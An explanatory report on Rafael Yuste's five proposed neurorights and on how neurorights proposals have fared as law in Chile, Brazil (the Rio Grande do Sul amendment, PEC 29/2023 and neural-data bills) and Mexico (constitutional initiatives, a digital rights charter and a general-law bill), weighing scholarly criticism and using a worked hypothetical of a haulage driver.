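# Rafael Yuste and neurorights legislation in Brazil, Mexico and the Latin American Parliament

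## Yuste's five neurorights and the ways they can become law

Neurorights are proposed legal rights that protect a person's brain activity, neural data and mind from misuse of neurotechnology. Neurotechnology means devices or methods that record or change brain activity, from electrodes implanted to calm the tremor of Parkinson's disease to headbands sold as sleep aids. Neural data is information from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. The best-known campaigner for neurorights is Rafael Yuste, a Madrid-trained physician who is now a professor of biological sciences at Columbia University. He helped inspire the BRAIN Initiative, the US research programme that President Obama launched in 2013, and chairs the Neurorights Foundation, a US non-profit that has advised legislators in Chile, Brazil and Mexico.

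### From a mouse experiment to a campaign

Yuste traces his interest in law to an experiment about ten years ago, which he described to a Spanish Senate committee (Senado, *Diario de Sesiones*, 2024). His laboratory first worked out what a mouse was seeing from the activity of its visual cortex. The researchers then used a laser to activate chosen neurons there, and the mouse behaved as if it saw an image that was not in front of it. Yuste says he did not sleep that night, because somebody may one day do the same to a person.

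In May 2017, Yuste brought some 25 neuroscientists, clinicians, ethicists and engineers to Columbia's Morningside campus. The Morningside Group, as they called themselves, published its conclusions in *Nature* that November as *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017). The paper groups the dangers under privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. The group wanted neural data to stay private unless a person explicitly opted in to sharing it, with strict limits on its sale, perhaps on the model of laws against selling human organs. It also recommended adding clauses on "neurorights" to international instruments such as the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Because the Declaration does not bind states, the group also asked for a new international convention that would list prohibited actions, with a United Nations working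 group to check compliance. It left national law to deliberative bodies that each government would set up.

Yuste then founded the Neurorights Foundation with Jared Genser, an international human rights lawyer known for defending political prisoners. Yuste still thinks a treaty backed by a UN agency would be the best solution. But he told the Senado that such a treaty is extremely hard to get, so the foundation works at the UN, national and state levels at the same time.

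### The five rights

The commentary's four concerns became five rights when agency and identity were split into separate rights. Yuste, Genser and Stephanie Herrmann, a law student then working with Genser, listed the five in *It's Time for Neuro-Rights* (Horizons, 2021). They are listed below, though their names vary slightly between texts.

Mental privacy means that nobody may decode the content of a person's mental activity without consent. *Neuro-Rights and New Charts of Digital Rights* (Yuste and de la Quadra-Salcedo, 2023) extends this right to the subconscious, arguing that neurons produce that too. The everyday example is a headset maker that sells its users' recordings. *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (Spichak, 2025) reports that the foundation surveyed 30 user agreements for consumer devices and found that 29 gave the company enough rights over the data to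 sell it to a third party. The agreements don't show how much a buyer could learn from the data. As an example of the state of the art, Yuste cites a Sydney study in which a cap of electrodes and an AI system recovered 40 to 50 per cent of the words that 19 volunteers were thinking.

The right to personal identity protects a person's sense of self from alteration by technology. Yuste and Goering cite a man who had used an implanted stimulator to treat depression for seven years. He told a focus group that he could no longer tell whether his behaviour towards other people came from the device, the illness or himself. He had agreed to the implant, and for such cases they asked only that consent forms warn of changes in mood and personality as well as surgical risks. In Spanish, Yuste has also described this right as protecting mental integrity, the term used in the Brazilian texts.

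Free will, or agency, means that a person's decisions come from that person's own brain, without interference from an outside device. The evidence of such interference comes from animals. The *Horizons* article describes a procedure in which scientists record a mouse's brain while it eats and later stimulate the same parts, which makes the mouse eat again whether it wants to or not. The nearest case in people is still hypothetical. It involves a brain-controlled prosthesis with an "auto-complete" function that finishes an action its user had only begun to intend.

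The right to fair access to mental augmentation means that improvements to memory or other capacities are shared justly, not reserved for the rich or well connected. Yuste points to a Boston University group that improved the memory of healthy volunteers by about 30 per cent using brain stimulation from outside the skull. If a clinic sold that treatment, the right would affect who could have it. Yuste offers no scheme for choosing recipients, and he told the senators that the choice was theirs.

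Protection from bias started as a right against prejudiced algorithms. Yuste, Genser and Herrmann imagine hiring software that misreads an applicant's brain data and rejects her. By 2024 Yuste was describing slanted information that a device writes into the brain and that the person mistakes for their own thought. A legislator would need different rules for the two, because testing an algorithm for fairness does not control what an implant may transmit.

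Also in 2017, the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno proposed a separate list of four rights: cognitive liberty (the freedom to decide for oneself whether to use neurotechnology), mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. According to IEEE Brain's *Brain Machine Interfaces, Artificial Intelligence and Neurorights*, they had reviewed the existing treaties and concluded that their safeguards might not be enough. Ienca writes in Sciena's *We must expand human rights to cover neurotechnology* that he and Andorno called these rights "neurorights".

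Mental privacy is on both Yuste's list and Ienca and Andorno's. Ienca and Andorno's cognitive liberty resembles Yuste's free will, and their psychological continuity resembles his personal identity, but they don't list rights concerning augmentation or bias. Later texts mix the two lists, which is unsurprising because the Neurorights Foundation names both 2017 papers as its basis and lists Ienca on its *Academic Supporters* page. Spain's 2021 Digital Rights Charter is an early example. The *Horizons* article says it includes all five of Yuste's rights, while the Government of Spain presents it as a pioneering text on cognitive liberty.

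### Chile's precedent

Chile was the first country to act. Yuste met Senator Guido Girardi in January 2019 to discuss a pilot amendment, according to the Neurorights Foundation's *Advocacy* page, and the foundation then worked with the Senate's lawyers on a text. Both chambers approved it unanimously, and President Sebastián Piñera signed it in October 2021. The amendment adds a short passage to Article 19 of the constitution. Yuste paraphrases it as protecting brain activity and the information that comes from it, but it does not list the five rights. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court unanimously ordered Emotiv, a US maker of brain-recording headsets, to erase the data it had collected on a former Chilean senator, who had sued under Article 19. Legislators elsewhere in the region could therefore model their own texts on Chile's amendment and cite the ruling.

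They had no Chilean statute to copy. According to the foundation's page, Chilean lawmakers approved a law on personal identity, free will and mental privacy in September 2021, but Yuste contradicted this in his December 2024 testimony. He described a companion bill on "neuroprotection" that the Senate had passed and Chile was still trying to enact, and said that no country yet had a law of that kind. His account is more detailed and safer to follow.

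### The legal forms and their force

Neurorights proposals in Latin America have taken several legal forms, and the same wording can be binding on a whole country or on no one, depending on the type of document legislators put it in.

| Form | Who adopts it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| National or federal constitutional amendment | The national legislature, usually by a special majority; some countries add further steps | Every public authority in the country; ordinary statutes must conform to it | Chile, 2021 |
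| State constitutional amendment | The legislature of one state | Authorities in that state, within the limits of the federal constitution | Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil, 2023 |
| Ordinary statute | A national or state legislature | The people, companies and authorities it covers, until a later statute changes it | Colorado, 2024 |
| Charter | A government or public body | Nobody; it guides policy | Spain's Digital Rights Charter, 2021 |
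| Model law | An international assembly | Nobody, until a national legislature enacts it | The text of the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament (Parlatino) |

Mexico also has general laws, a type of statute that the federal Congress uses to bind both the federation and the states and to divide tasks between them.

A constitutional clause ranks highest but leaves open details such as what counts as neural data, what makes consent valid and which agency inspects headsets. In an interview with Iriarte Rivas and Olivares Muñoz (2021), *Rafael Yuste, neurobiólogo profesor en la Universidad de Columbia, sobre neuroderechos*, Yuste said that rights would be a dead letter without national legislation. He has described two kinds of statute that could put the rights into effect. Colorado and California define neural data and place it under their existing privacy laws. The Chilean bill would instead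 treat every neurotechnology as medical, so even a meditation headband would need approval from the national health institute.

A Spanish senator asked Yuste whether it would be better to regulate the technologies themselves. Yuste answered that they change too fast, and that rights set a goal that companies must then respect. He does not insist on putting neurorights in a constitution. His father, a former lawyer for the Spanish parliament, told him that amending Spain's constitution would be madness, and Yuste recommends a statute there.

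### Bublitz's objections and the foundation's reply

Jan Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg, thinks the lobbying should stop. In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), he accepts that neurotechnology can violate human rights and that some laws will probably have to change, but he rejects new human rights as the way to change them.

Bublitz's general worry is rights inflation. Human rights are few and override the will of majorities, and they lose force if every legitimate concern becomes one. Strict rules on neural data could also obstruct medical research, and a strong right to mental privacy could keep evidence out of a criminal trial. He therefore argues that anyone who proposes a new right has to show the need for it. He borrows a test that the legal scholar Philip Alston put forward in 1984. Among other things, a new human right should express a fundamental value, add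 to existing law, be capable of winning very wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. Bublitz concludes that none of the five neurorights passes.

The rights to personal identity and free will fail because they are too vague. "Identity" can mean being the same person over time, having a certain character, or belonging to a group. The foundation's website promised people "ultimate control" over their decisions, but philosophers of free will dispute whether anybody has such control. A year earlier, in the interview with Iriarte Rivas and Olivares Muñoz, Yuste had argued that the existing rights are the vague ones, because ten people asked what personal dignity means will give ten answers. He may be right about dignity, but a judge would still not know what free will requires.

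The two sides are more evenly matched on whether neurorights overlap with existing rights. Bublitz holds that the general right to privacy already includes privacy of the mind, and that European legislators who worry about neural data could simply add it to the list of sensitive data, next to genetic data. He argues that the drafters of human rights use general words so that courts can apply them to things nobody foresaw, as nobody foresaw brain implants in 1948. Yuste replies that ordinary data laws cover where you go and what you write, whereas brain data concerns what you think, and that nobody in 1948 saw a need to protect the self from being changed. He told Spichak that some of the criticism was "poorly informed" and that some critics may take money from the industry. The experts Spichak interviewed disclosed no funding from neurotechnology companies.

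The Chilean law professors Danielle Zaror Miralles and Pablo Contreras argue that the new clause was irrelevant to the Emotiv case, because existing data protection law accounted for the deletion. Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer, warns that when campaigners say current rights do not cover brain data, they give companies "a free pass" before anyone has tested those rights in court.

Bublitz also objects to who is drafting the rights, since knowing the brain is different from knowing how to regulate. He found no peer-reviewed work in human rights or constitutional law that clearly defined any of the five rights except mental privacy. Yuste told Spain's senators that scientists have no mandate to decide. "We advise you", he said, and the decision is yours. This understates the foundation's role, since he said in the same testimony that it had helped create Chile's amendment and had proposed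 California's law. It also doesn't answer the objection that legislators rely on scientists because they cannot check the advice themselves. The involvement of Genser, a human rights lawyer, is a better answer, at least on the legal side.

Three months after Bublitz's article, the foundation published the kind of legal review he had found missing. In *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology*, Genser, Herrmann and Yuste (2022) examined seven UN treaties and called them "ill-equipped to protect neurorights". Their most persuasive example is the UN convention against torture, whose definition requires severe pain or suffering, so interrogators who used a painless headset to draw a confession from a prisoner might fall outside it. But they also found that existing treaties already protect agency to some extent, and their remedies are cautious. They want the UN's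 treaty committees to reinterpret existing texts and the UN to consider a non-binding declaration, and would think about a new treaty only if gaps remain after that. This is close to Bublitz's advice to develop existing rights before inventing others. Diego Borbón remains unconvinced. According to a summary of his later chapter in the University of Zurich's *New Publication*, he reviewed the foundation's reports and the Latin American initiatives, and argues that they declare existing rights inadequate without enough legal justification. In Latin America, the foundation had begun with a constitution instead of waiting for treaties to be reinterpreted.

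## Brazil: the Rio Grande do Sul amendment and the stalled federal proposal

Brazil has one neurorights clause in force, in the constitution of Rio Grande do Sul, its southernmost state. A proposal to amend the federal constitution has sat in a Senate committee since June 2023. Both texts use the term mental integrity, meaning the protection of a person's mind from unauthorised interference. The lawyer Camila Pintarelli promoted both.

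### The state amendment

Constitutional Amendment No. 85, dated 20 December 2023 and published in the state assembly's gazette the next day, rewrites one sentence of the state constitution, the sole paragraph of Article 235. As printed in the Assembleia Legislativa do Estado do Rio Grande do Sul's *Constituição do Estado do Rio Grande do Sul* (1989), the sentence now requires policy and research in science and technology to rest on respect for life, health, human dignity, the mental integrity of the human being ("à integridade mental do ser humano") and the cultural values of the people, as well as on care for the environment and the use of natural resources.

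Article 235 is in the constitution's section on science and technology. Its opening sentence assigns the state's science policy to a body with members from the scientific community and the wider society. The timeline in the Neurorights Foundation's *Neurorights in Brazil* wrongly gives the amended article as 234. Article 234 also concerns science policy and lists ways for the state to promote research, including research on coal.

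Neither article grants rights to individuals, although the state constitution does so elsewhere. Article 23, for example, lets anyone see and correct what public databases hold about them, and bars those databases from recording a person's political, philosophical or religious convictions. Amendment 85 could have added neural data to that article, but instead it sets out a principle for the people who plan, fund and carry out research.

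The amendment does not define mental integrity or mention neurotechnology, and it creates no agency or penalty. *Neurorights as fundamental rights* (Gabardo and Machado, 2025) reviews Brazil's neurorights measures and cites no state law or court ruling that applies the amendment.

Suppose a haulage company in Porto Alegre, the state capital, orders a driver to wear a headset that records her brain activity and warns her manager when she is tired. She wants to refuse and to have the existing recordings erased. Article 235 would help her very little, because it covers science policy and research rather than the running of a fleet. The state could not easily extend the principle to employers, because labour law and data protection are largely federal matters.

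It is also unclear whether the headset interferes with her mental integrity, since it records her brain activity without changing it. In *Neurorights as Fundamental Rights in the 1988 Federal Constitution*, Resende (2025) quotes a test from Ienca and Andorno, who proposed the rival list of neurorights. An action threatens mental integrity under this test only if it involves direct access to neural signals and manipulation of them, happens without informed consent, and causes psychological harm. The headset doesn't manipulate neural signals, so it would instead raise a question of mental privacy, which the amendment leaves out. The driver might succeed under a wider definition that Resende also cites, which forbids accessing or interpreting a person's mental state in order to influence them.

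Her stronger claims are under federal law. Article 5 of the federal constitution, as published by the Chamber of Deputies, makes private life inviolable and gives people a right to compensation for violations. Congress added personal data protection to the article in February 2022, and the federal General Data Protection Law of 2018 contains the detailed rules. Resende argues that brain data already counts as personal data because brain signals can identify the person they come from. A driver in São Paulo, which has no neurorights amendment, could make the same claims.

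The amendment would matter more if the headset were part of a publicly funded experiment. Article 236 requires the state to give at least 1.5 per cent of its net tax revenue to a research foundation. If that foundation paid a university to test the headset on the company's drivers, the driver could argue that the foundation had to consider her mental integrity first. A court might then stop or change the experiment, but she would probably still need federal law to get compensation.

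### PEC 29/2023 in the Senate

PEC 29/2023, a proposed constitutional amendment (*proposta de emenda à constituição*, or PEC), would add the protection of mental integrity and algorithmic transparency to Article 5, the federal constitution's list of fundamental rights. The driver could then invoke a right of her own anywhere in Brazil, although a court would still have to decide whether that right covers recording.

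Randolfe Rodrigues, a senator for the northern state of Amapá, is the first of 27 signatories to the Senado Federal's *Proposta de Emenda à Constituição n° 29, de 2023* (2023). They range from members of the Workers' Party to Hamilton Mourão, who was vice-president under Jair Bolsonaro. Alex Rodrigues (2024), in *Bill outlines protection for mental privacy in the age of neurotech*, a report for the public news agency Agência Brasil, highlights both their number and their political variety. However, 27 is only the minimum, because the constitution requires a third of the Senate's 81 members to sign before senators can propose an amendment.

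To pass, the amendment needs three-fifths of each house in two rounds of voting. That means 49 senators, 22 more than signed the proposal, and 308 of the 513 deputies. The president cannot veto constitutional amendments.

According to Gabardo and Machado, the proposal responds to the influence of social networks and their algorithms on the human mind, as well as to neurotechnology. They describe such algorithms as often secret and protected by copyright, which suggests why the proposal includes algorithmic transparency. People can hardly object to a system that steers their attention if nobody outside the company knows how it works.

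A social media feed would not violate mental integrity under Ienca and Andorno's test, because it has no direct access to neural signals. If mental integrity covers feeds, it must mean something much wider, and judges would have to decide when advertising, political campaigning or ordinary persuasion violates it. Bublitz's complaint that the new rights are too vague applies more strongly to this broad wording than to a clause limited to brain devices.

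The Senate registered the proposal on 13 June 2023. On 26 June, the Senate's presidency referred it to the Committee on Constitution, Justice and Citizenship, which examines whether proposals are constitutional. The committee's chair must appoint a rapporteur, a member who writes an opinion for the others to vote on. In March 2024, Alex Rodrigues reported that the chair, Davi Alcolumbre, had not yet chosen one. In August 2026, the Senate still listed the proposal as awaiting a rapporteur.

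The only later entries are two letters from the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB), dated 23 and 24 October 2024. The Senate filed both under the proposal's title without noting whether the institute supports the proposal, and recorded no action in response.

The committee has meanwhile moved other amendments forward. Its agenda for 2 September 2026, the Senado Federal's *Pauta da 13ª Reunião* (2026), includes one proposal from 2019 and another from 2025, with Omar Aziz and Rogério Carvalho as their rapporteurs. Both had signed PEC 29/2023. The delay began under an earlier chair, and by the time of this agenda Otto Alencar chaired the committee.

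When the present legislature ends early in 2027, the Senate will shelve most unfinished proposals under its rules, which exempt, among others, those whose authors remain in office. PEC 29/2023 may therefore survive, though that alone would not bring it closer to a vote. Its survival depends on which of its signatories still have seats and how the Senate applies the exemption to a text with 27 authors.

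Gabardo and Machado quote a claim that the proposal made Brazil the second country to show constitutional concern for protecting the human mind from technology. The claim is generous, since no committee has written an opinion on the proposal.

### Bills on neural data

Federal deputies have also tried ordinary legislation, and they started earlier. In April 2021, six months before Chile's president signed that country's amendment, the deputy Carlos Henrique Gaguim introduced bill PL 1229/2021 to protect data from the central nervous system. According to Gabardo and Machado, he called in his justification for five rights almost identical to those on Yuste's list. He also argued that taking data straight from the brain was riskier than collecting it from the internet and social networks.

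Gaguim presented a replacement bill, PL 522/2022, on 9 March 2022 and withdrew the first one six days later. The new bill would amend the General Data Protection Law to define neural data, neurotechnology and brain-computer interfaces (systems that turn brain signals into commands for a device), class neural data as sensitive and set rules for processing it. On 23 October 2024 Adriana Ventura, the bill's rapporteur in the lower house's health committee, recommended approval with a substitute text that treats neural data as health data. Gabardo and Machado, who consulted the house's website in May 2025, report no later step.

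This modest bill might help the driver more than the constitutional amendment would. It would make clear that her recordings are sensitive data and bring them under the rules of an existing law, which is roughly what Bublitz recommends for Europe. Ventura's version is simpler still, because the law already treats health data as sensitive. But neither version covers devices that alter brain activity, except through rules on the data they use.

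A third bill, PL 2174/2023, is far more ambitious. It would make the state responsible for guaranteeing neurorights and lists seven, including cognitive freedom, neuroscientific education and protection from discrimination based on neurological characteristics. The list is open, so others could be added. The deputy Rubens Pereira Júnior introduced the bill in April 2023, about seven weeks before the Senate registered PEC 29/2023.

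### Who brought the idea to Brazil

Pintarelli is a state attorney for São Paulo, so she had no official role in the politics of Rio Grande do Sul. According to her World Economic Forum profile, she took the idea of a constitutional right to mental integrity to the Federal Senate and also took the issue to the Rio Grande do Sul assembly. People usually write such profiles themselves or help write them, but other sources support much of this account. Alex Rodrigues reports that she helped draft PEC 29/2023, and Gabardo and Machado write that she presented the drafts of both the federal and state texts.

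She wants legislators to act now more because of consumer products than medicine. She told Agência Brasil that hospitals use neurotechnology under strict control, while companies have begun to sell, without any control, headbands and helmets that record brain activity. She conceded that such products are still few, but expects legislators to miss their chance if they wait for the market to grow. The state amendment barely affects that market, since it has no provisions on the sale of devices or of the data they collect.

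The foundation's influence on the federal text is also well documented. Alex Rodrigues describes PEC 29/2023 as inspired by a proposal from the Neurorights Foundation and by Chile's amendment. None of these accounts credits Yuste himself with drafting either Brazilian text.

Most of the evidence for the Neurorights Foundation's direct work in Brazil comes from the foundation itself. It reports a "collaboration" on 6 July 2023 with Pintarelli and Gabriel Souza, the vice-governor of Rio Grande do Sul, to discuss "Brazil's constitutional amendment on Neurorights". Souza was a useful ally because he had presided over the state assembly in 2021. The Senate had registered PEC 29/2023 three weeks earlier, so the meeting cannot have prompted the federal proposal. It could have helped the state amendment, which followed five months later, but the foundation's entry does not mention a state text. The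 foundation also took part in a seminar at the University of Fortaleza that October and says it supported a new postgraduate course on neurorights at the University of São Paulo.

The dates in the foundation's timeline need checking against official dates. It lists Brazil as officially proposing a constitutional amendment on 12 June 2022, a year and a day before the Senate's first entry. The year is probably a mistake, since the proposal has a 2023 number. The timeline also dates Randolfe Rodrigues's announcement of the bill to 16 October 2023, when it had been in committee for almost four months.

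The claim that the state assembly unanimously supported the amendment also comes from the campaigners. The foundation dates the unanimous support to October 2023, and according to Pintarelli's profile, all the state's legislators backed the change. The published amendment carries the signatures of the assembly's presiding board but no vote count. Unanimity is plausible because the amendment added only a few words about research ethics and burdened nobody. For the same reason, a unanimous vote would be weak evidence of how legislators might vote on rules for companies.

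### Are neurorights already in the constitution?

Brazilian scholars disagree about how much an express amendment would add. Resende, a law professor and public prosecutor in the state of Sergipe, argues that neurorights are already part of the 1988 constitution. He relies on Article 5, paragraph 2, under which the rights written in the constitution do not exclude others that follow from its principles or from Brazil's treaties. A right can therefore be fundamental because of its content, even if it is unwritten.

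Resende draws that content from human dignity, a founding principle of the Brazilian state. He places autonomy, the capacity to decide without coercion or manipulation, at the core of dignity. A device that reads or alters thoughts threatens this capacity, so he concludes that the constitution must protect the brain against it. He derives the same four rights as Ienca and Andorno, including mental privacy.

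If Resende is right, the four rights would apply immediately, without any vote in Congress. Courts could strike down statutes that breach them, and even a constitutional amendment could not abolish them. They would protect everyone, including foreigners who do not live in Brazil. They would bind the state and, to some extent, private companies, so the driver could already rely on mental privacy against her employer.

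Resende's argument has a weak point. He leaves out two of Yuste's rights, fair access to augmentation and protection from bias, partly because they follow easily from existing rights to equality and non-discrimination. But mental privacy seems to follow just as easily from the existing right to privacy. He replies that privacy, liberty and the other written rights do not address neurotechnology directly, but neither does the right to equality.

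Gabardo and Machado agree that the constitution protects neurorights implicitly, and they adopt all five from Yuste's list. They still want Congress to pass PEC 29/2023, with data protection as their model. In 2020 a provisional measure required telephone companies to share their customers' data with the national statistics institute during the pandemic. The Supreme Federal Court suspended the measure and recognised data protection as a fundamental right, although the constitution did not yet mention it. Congress added the right to Article 5 two years later.

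This precedent supports Resende at least as much as it supports Gabardo and Machado, because the court protected people's data before the amendment existed. Gabardo and Machado answer that an unwritten right isn't safe in Brazil because its decision-making bodies change their values and interpretations too much. They argue that an express right would restrain both judges and legislators and would carry symbolic force. They have a point about whether the right exists, since the only judgment on neurotechnology they discuss is Chile's Emotiv ruling, and a Brazilian claimant who relied on an implicit neuroright would be asking a judge to take a new step. But PEC 29/2023 would restrain judges much less on what the right contains, because they would have to decide for themselves what mental integrity means.

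Gabardo and Machado also discuss scholars who oppose a constitutional clause. Raúl Madrid and María da Paz Madrid think the constitutional right to privacy is enough, and would protect neural data through a precisely worded statute. Pierangelo Blandino reached a similar view of Chile's amendment. Gabardo and Machado respond that neurotechnology also affects how people form opinions and make decisions, which the right to privacy does not fully cover. That is a fair reply for devices that stimulate the brain, but the case for a statute such as PL 522/2022 is stronger for headsets that only record brain activity.

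"Neurorights as Fundamental Rights" accepts that a constitutional right would still need further rules on prohibited conduct and sanctions, and perhaps specialised institutions. The published *Review of the article "Neurorights as Fundamental Rights"* is favourable overall but asks for more discussion of the regulatory problems that would follow constitutional recognition.

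## Mexico: constitutional proposals from 2023 to 2026

Mexico has no neurorights law, but since August 2023 its legislators have proposed three constitutional amendments on neurorights, a 200-page bill for a general law, and an AI bill with a neurorights clause. All five are initiatives, the Mexican term for bills and proposed amendments that legislators have formally presented but Congress has not passed. Mexican authorities have adopted only a non-binding charter on neurorights.

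Under Article 135 of the constitution, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the members present in each chamber of Congress, then approval by a majority of the legislatures of the 31 states and Mexico City, which means at least 17. The number of votes needed in Congress depends on attendance. The Cámara de Diputados' *Resumen Sesión Ordinaria Celebrada No. 27* (2026), the lower house's summary of the sitting that received the latest amendment, records 333 of the 500 deputies as registered at the start. At that attendance, an amendment would need 222 votes, compared with 334 in a full chamber. Brazil bases its threshold on all members, present or not, and its states do not vote on amendments.

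### The 2023 initiative on mental privacy and integrity

A deputy of Morena, the governing party, made the first proposal in August 2023. It would add mental privacy and mental integrity to Article 4, which already includes the equality of women and men and the right to health protection. The proposal would forbid any technological change to a person's mental integrity, with no stated exception for people who consent.

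The Neurorights Foundation says on its *Latin America* page that its team addressed the Chamber of Deputies in July 2023 with Fundación Kamanau, a non-profit that promotes science and technology with a human rights approach. The foundation says this led to the initiative's formal introduction on 1 August. The timing makes that plausible, but the foundation describes advocacy and does not say who wrote the clause. It also describes its work across Latin America as helping to craft "narrowly tailored legal protections", which is hard to reconcile with a ban that has no consent exception.

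Kamanau has also published a book for the campaign, *En defensa de los neuroderechos* (Sánchez, Colombara and Monti, 2024). This public-domain collection of opinion pieces covers mental privacy and court protection, and opens with an essay by Yuste called "A historic step".

The law firm ECIJA (2024) reported in May 2024 that there had been no news of the initiative since its presentation. Some Morena deputies were still interested in the subject. María Eugenia Hernández Pérez, the group's coordinator for science and innovation, opened a forum on neurorights in January 2024. According to Talla Política's *Llama diputada de Morena a fortalecer los neuroderechos de usuarios de tecnologías* (2024), she called for stronger legal protection because brain data was becoming easier to access and manipulate. Efekto10's *Fundamental, regular neurotecnología y defender neuroderechos* (2024) reported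 that a week later she presented the results of four months' work with researchers and with participants from Brazil, Chile, Uruguay and UNESCO. The Congress that had received the initiative ended its term in August 2024.

### The digital rights charter

The National Transparency System, a network of federal and state bodies for access to information and data protection, approved its Charter of Rights of the Person in the Digital Environment in August 2023 and presented it that November. Mexico's data protection authority, INAI, coordinated the network. The charter's seventh chapter calls for recognizing all five of Yuste's neurorights, in slightly different words.

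In its October 2023 newsletter, the Neurorights Foundation wrongly called the charter national law. The charter's subtitle is "code of good practice", and Alejandra Lagunes, then a senator for the Green Party, acknowledged that it has no binding force. Lagunes (2024), in *Ley General de Neuroderechos y Neurotecnologías*, still valued it as a sign of national concern about neural data. On its current page, the foundation says, more carefully but still generously, that Mexican authorities adopted the charter and made neurorights part of a consumer protection strategy. A company that sold its customers' brain recordings would not break any law by ignoring the charter, and the customers would still have to rely on ordinary data protection law.

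Congress abolished INAI in 2025 and moved its data protection work to a government ministry. INAI had been the institution best placed to persuade companies and public bodies to follow the charter, which had no legal force.

### Lagunes's bill for a general law

In September 2023, while the first initiative was pending in the Chamber of Deputies, 17 senators from several parties presented a different amendment. They included Lagunes and Xóchitl Gálvez, who became the main opposition candidate for president the next year. The senators proposed to change Article 73, which lists the powers of Congress, instead of Article 4. The change would allow Congress to legislate on neurorights and neurotechnology. Congress needs this kind of constitutional authority to pass a general law.

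Lagunes presented her bill for such a law in July 2024, before Congress had passed the amendment meant to authorise it. The part of the bill that would amend the General Health Law had a firmer basis, because the constitution already lets Congress divide responsibility for health between the federation and the states. It would make procedures to monitor or modify the nervous system a matter of general health, alongside the human genome. But health powers would be a weak basis for the bill's rules on video games or courtroom evidence.

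The bill grew out of 20 working sessions with experts, totaling more than 50 hours. Of the 19 participants it lists, seven worked at INAI, including one of its commissioners. Others were lawyers, data protection consultants and academics, with two researchers from institutions in Argentina and Britain. The bill lists nobody as representing the Neurorights Foundation or Kamanau. Yuste's influence is clearer in the bill's sources. Lagunes describes *It's Time for Neuro-Rights*, his 2021 article with Genser and Herrmann, as a foundational document in the worldwide debate. She reproduces its five rights and calls both the article and the Latin American Parliament's model law necessary references for new legislation.

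The bill turns those ideas into at least ten rights for users of neurotechnology, including informed consent, privacy, deletion of neural data, fair access, freedom from discrimination and compensation for harm. Consent must be voluntary, explicit and renewable, and the person must first learn about the medium- and long-term effects. Neural data would count as sensitive personal data. The bill prohibits using neurotechnology for torture, coercive control or manipulation without consent. It also forbids profiles based on neural data when they violate human dignity or human rights, with exceptions for medical purposes and vital interests.

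Developers would have to build security and privacy into their devices, manage risks, undergo regular audits and report security breaches within 72 hours of confirming them. They would also need a certificate for each device. Nobody in Mexico could sell, buy or use neurotechnology without one, so refusal of a certificate would itself be a severe sanction. The changes to the General Health Law add specific penalties for breaking the new health rules.

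The haulage driver whose employer orders her to wear a fatigue headset would be much better protected under this bill than under any of the Brazilian texts. Her employer would have to explain the headset and obtain her consent, which she could withdraw at any time without negative consequences. She could also ask for her recordings to be deleted. But the bill would allow employers to use neural data in decisions on hiring, promotion and dismissal, as long as those decisions are fair, transparent and based on objective criteria. A driver who agreed to wear the headset might therefore lose her job because of what it recorded.

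The bill's weakest point is its definition of neurotechnology, which includes any technology or procedure that directly or indirectly evaluates, accesses, manipulates or modifies the nervous system or mental activity. Read literally, this covers written school exams, which evaluate mental activity, and psychotherapy, which is meant to change it. Legislators presumably did not intend the bill's certificate requirement to apply to teachers. A definition limited to devices and methods that measure or alter the nervous system itself would avoid the problem.

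The regulator is also poorly suited to its duties. The bill would create a Commission on Neuroethics and Neurolaw under the federal executive, with members from government, industry, universities and civil society. The commission would be a consultative and coordinating body, yet it would also supervise police use of neurotechnology, authorise military use, and set certification criteria with COFEPRIS, the federal health-risk regulator. Its technical council would have to meet only twice a year. Because the commission would answer to the executive, it might find it hard to refuse the executive's security forces, although human rights bodies could audit the register of military uses.

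Lagunes submitted the bill to the Permanent Commission, the smaller body that sits while Congress is in recess, a few weeks before the legislature and her term ended. Congress never enacted it. In March 2026 a group of deputies again argued that Mexico had to create a legal framework for neurotechnology.

### The 2026 initiative

Those deputies presented a new amendment to Article 4 on 19 March 2026. Its leading authors are Ricardo Monreal, Olga Sánchez Cordero, Alfonso Ramírez Cuéllar and Leonel Godoy. Monreal became the leader of Morena's deputies in 2024, and Sánchez Cordero is a former Supreme Court justice and interior minister.

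All four deputies belong to Morena, but the Cámara de Diputados' *Análisis técnico preliminar* (2026) gives their parliamentary group as "PAN, PRI, PT, PVEM y MC". The full text in the Gaceta Parlamentaria (2026), the chamber's official gazette, shows that 17 of the 23 signatories are from Morena and the other six are from the five listed parties. Whoever filled in the party entry seems to have included only the parties that co-signed with Morena.

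The signatures therefore come from all six groups in the chamber, but they fall short of a cross-party agreement, since four of the other groups supplied one deputy each and the Greens supplied two. One of the Greens, María Graciela Gaitán Díaz, had also signed the senators' amendment in 2023. Monreal's support probably matters more, because Morena and its allies won over two thirds of the chamber's seats in 2024.

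The proposed clause gives everyone the right to exercise their neurorights and have them protected. It defines these as rights related to the protection of brain activity, personal identity, mental privacy and cognitive self-determination when neurotechnology is used. Cognitive self-determination is close to Ienca and Andorno's cognitive liberty. The definition omits fair access to augmentation and protection from bias, although both concerns appear in the proposal's stated reasons, and the clause requires the state to prevent and punish discrimination.

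The next part of the clause is almost a copy of Chile's amendment. It requires a law to set the requirements, conditions and restrictions for using neurotechnology on people, and to especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The Mexican text covers only neurotechnology, whereas Chile's covers scientific and technological development in general. The Mexican proposal would also put the word "neurorights" into the constitution, which Chile's amendment did not do.

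Congress would have 365 days from the day after the amendment took effect to pass a general law. The law would have to include at least human dignity, informed consent, proportionality, legitimate purpose and security of neural data. This requirement appears in a transitional article. Unlike the senators in 2023, the deputies do not propose to change Article 73, and they set no consequence for missing the deadline. Until Congress passed the law, judges applying the constitutional right to neurorights would have very little guidance on what it requires. Bublitz's objection about vagueness applies particularly to this period.

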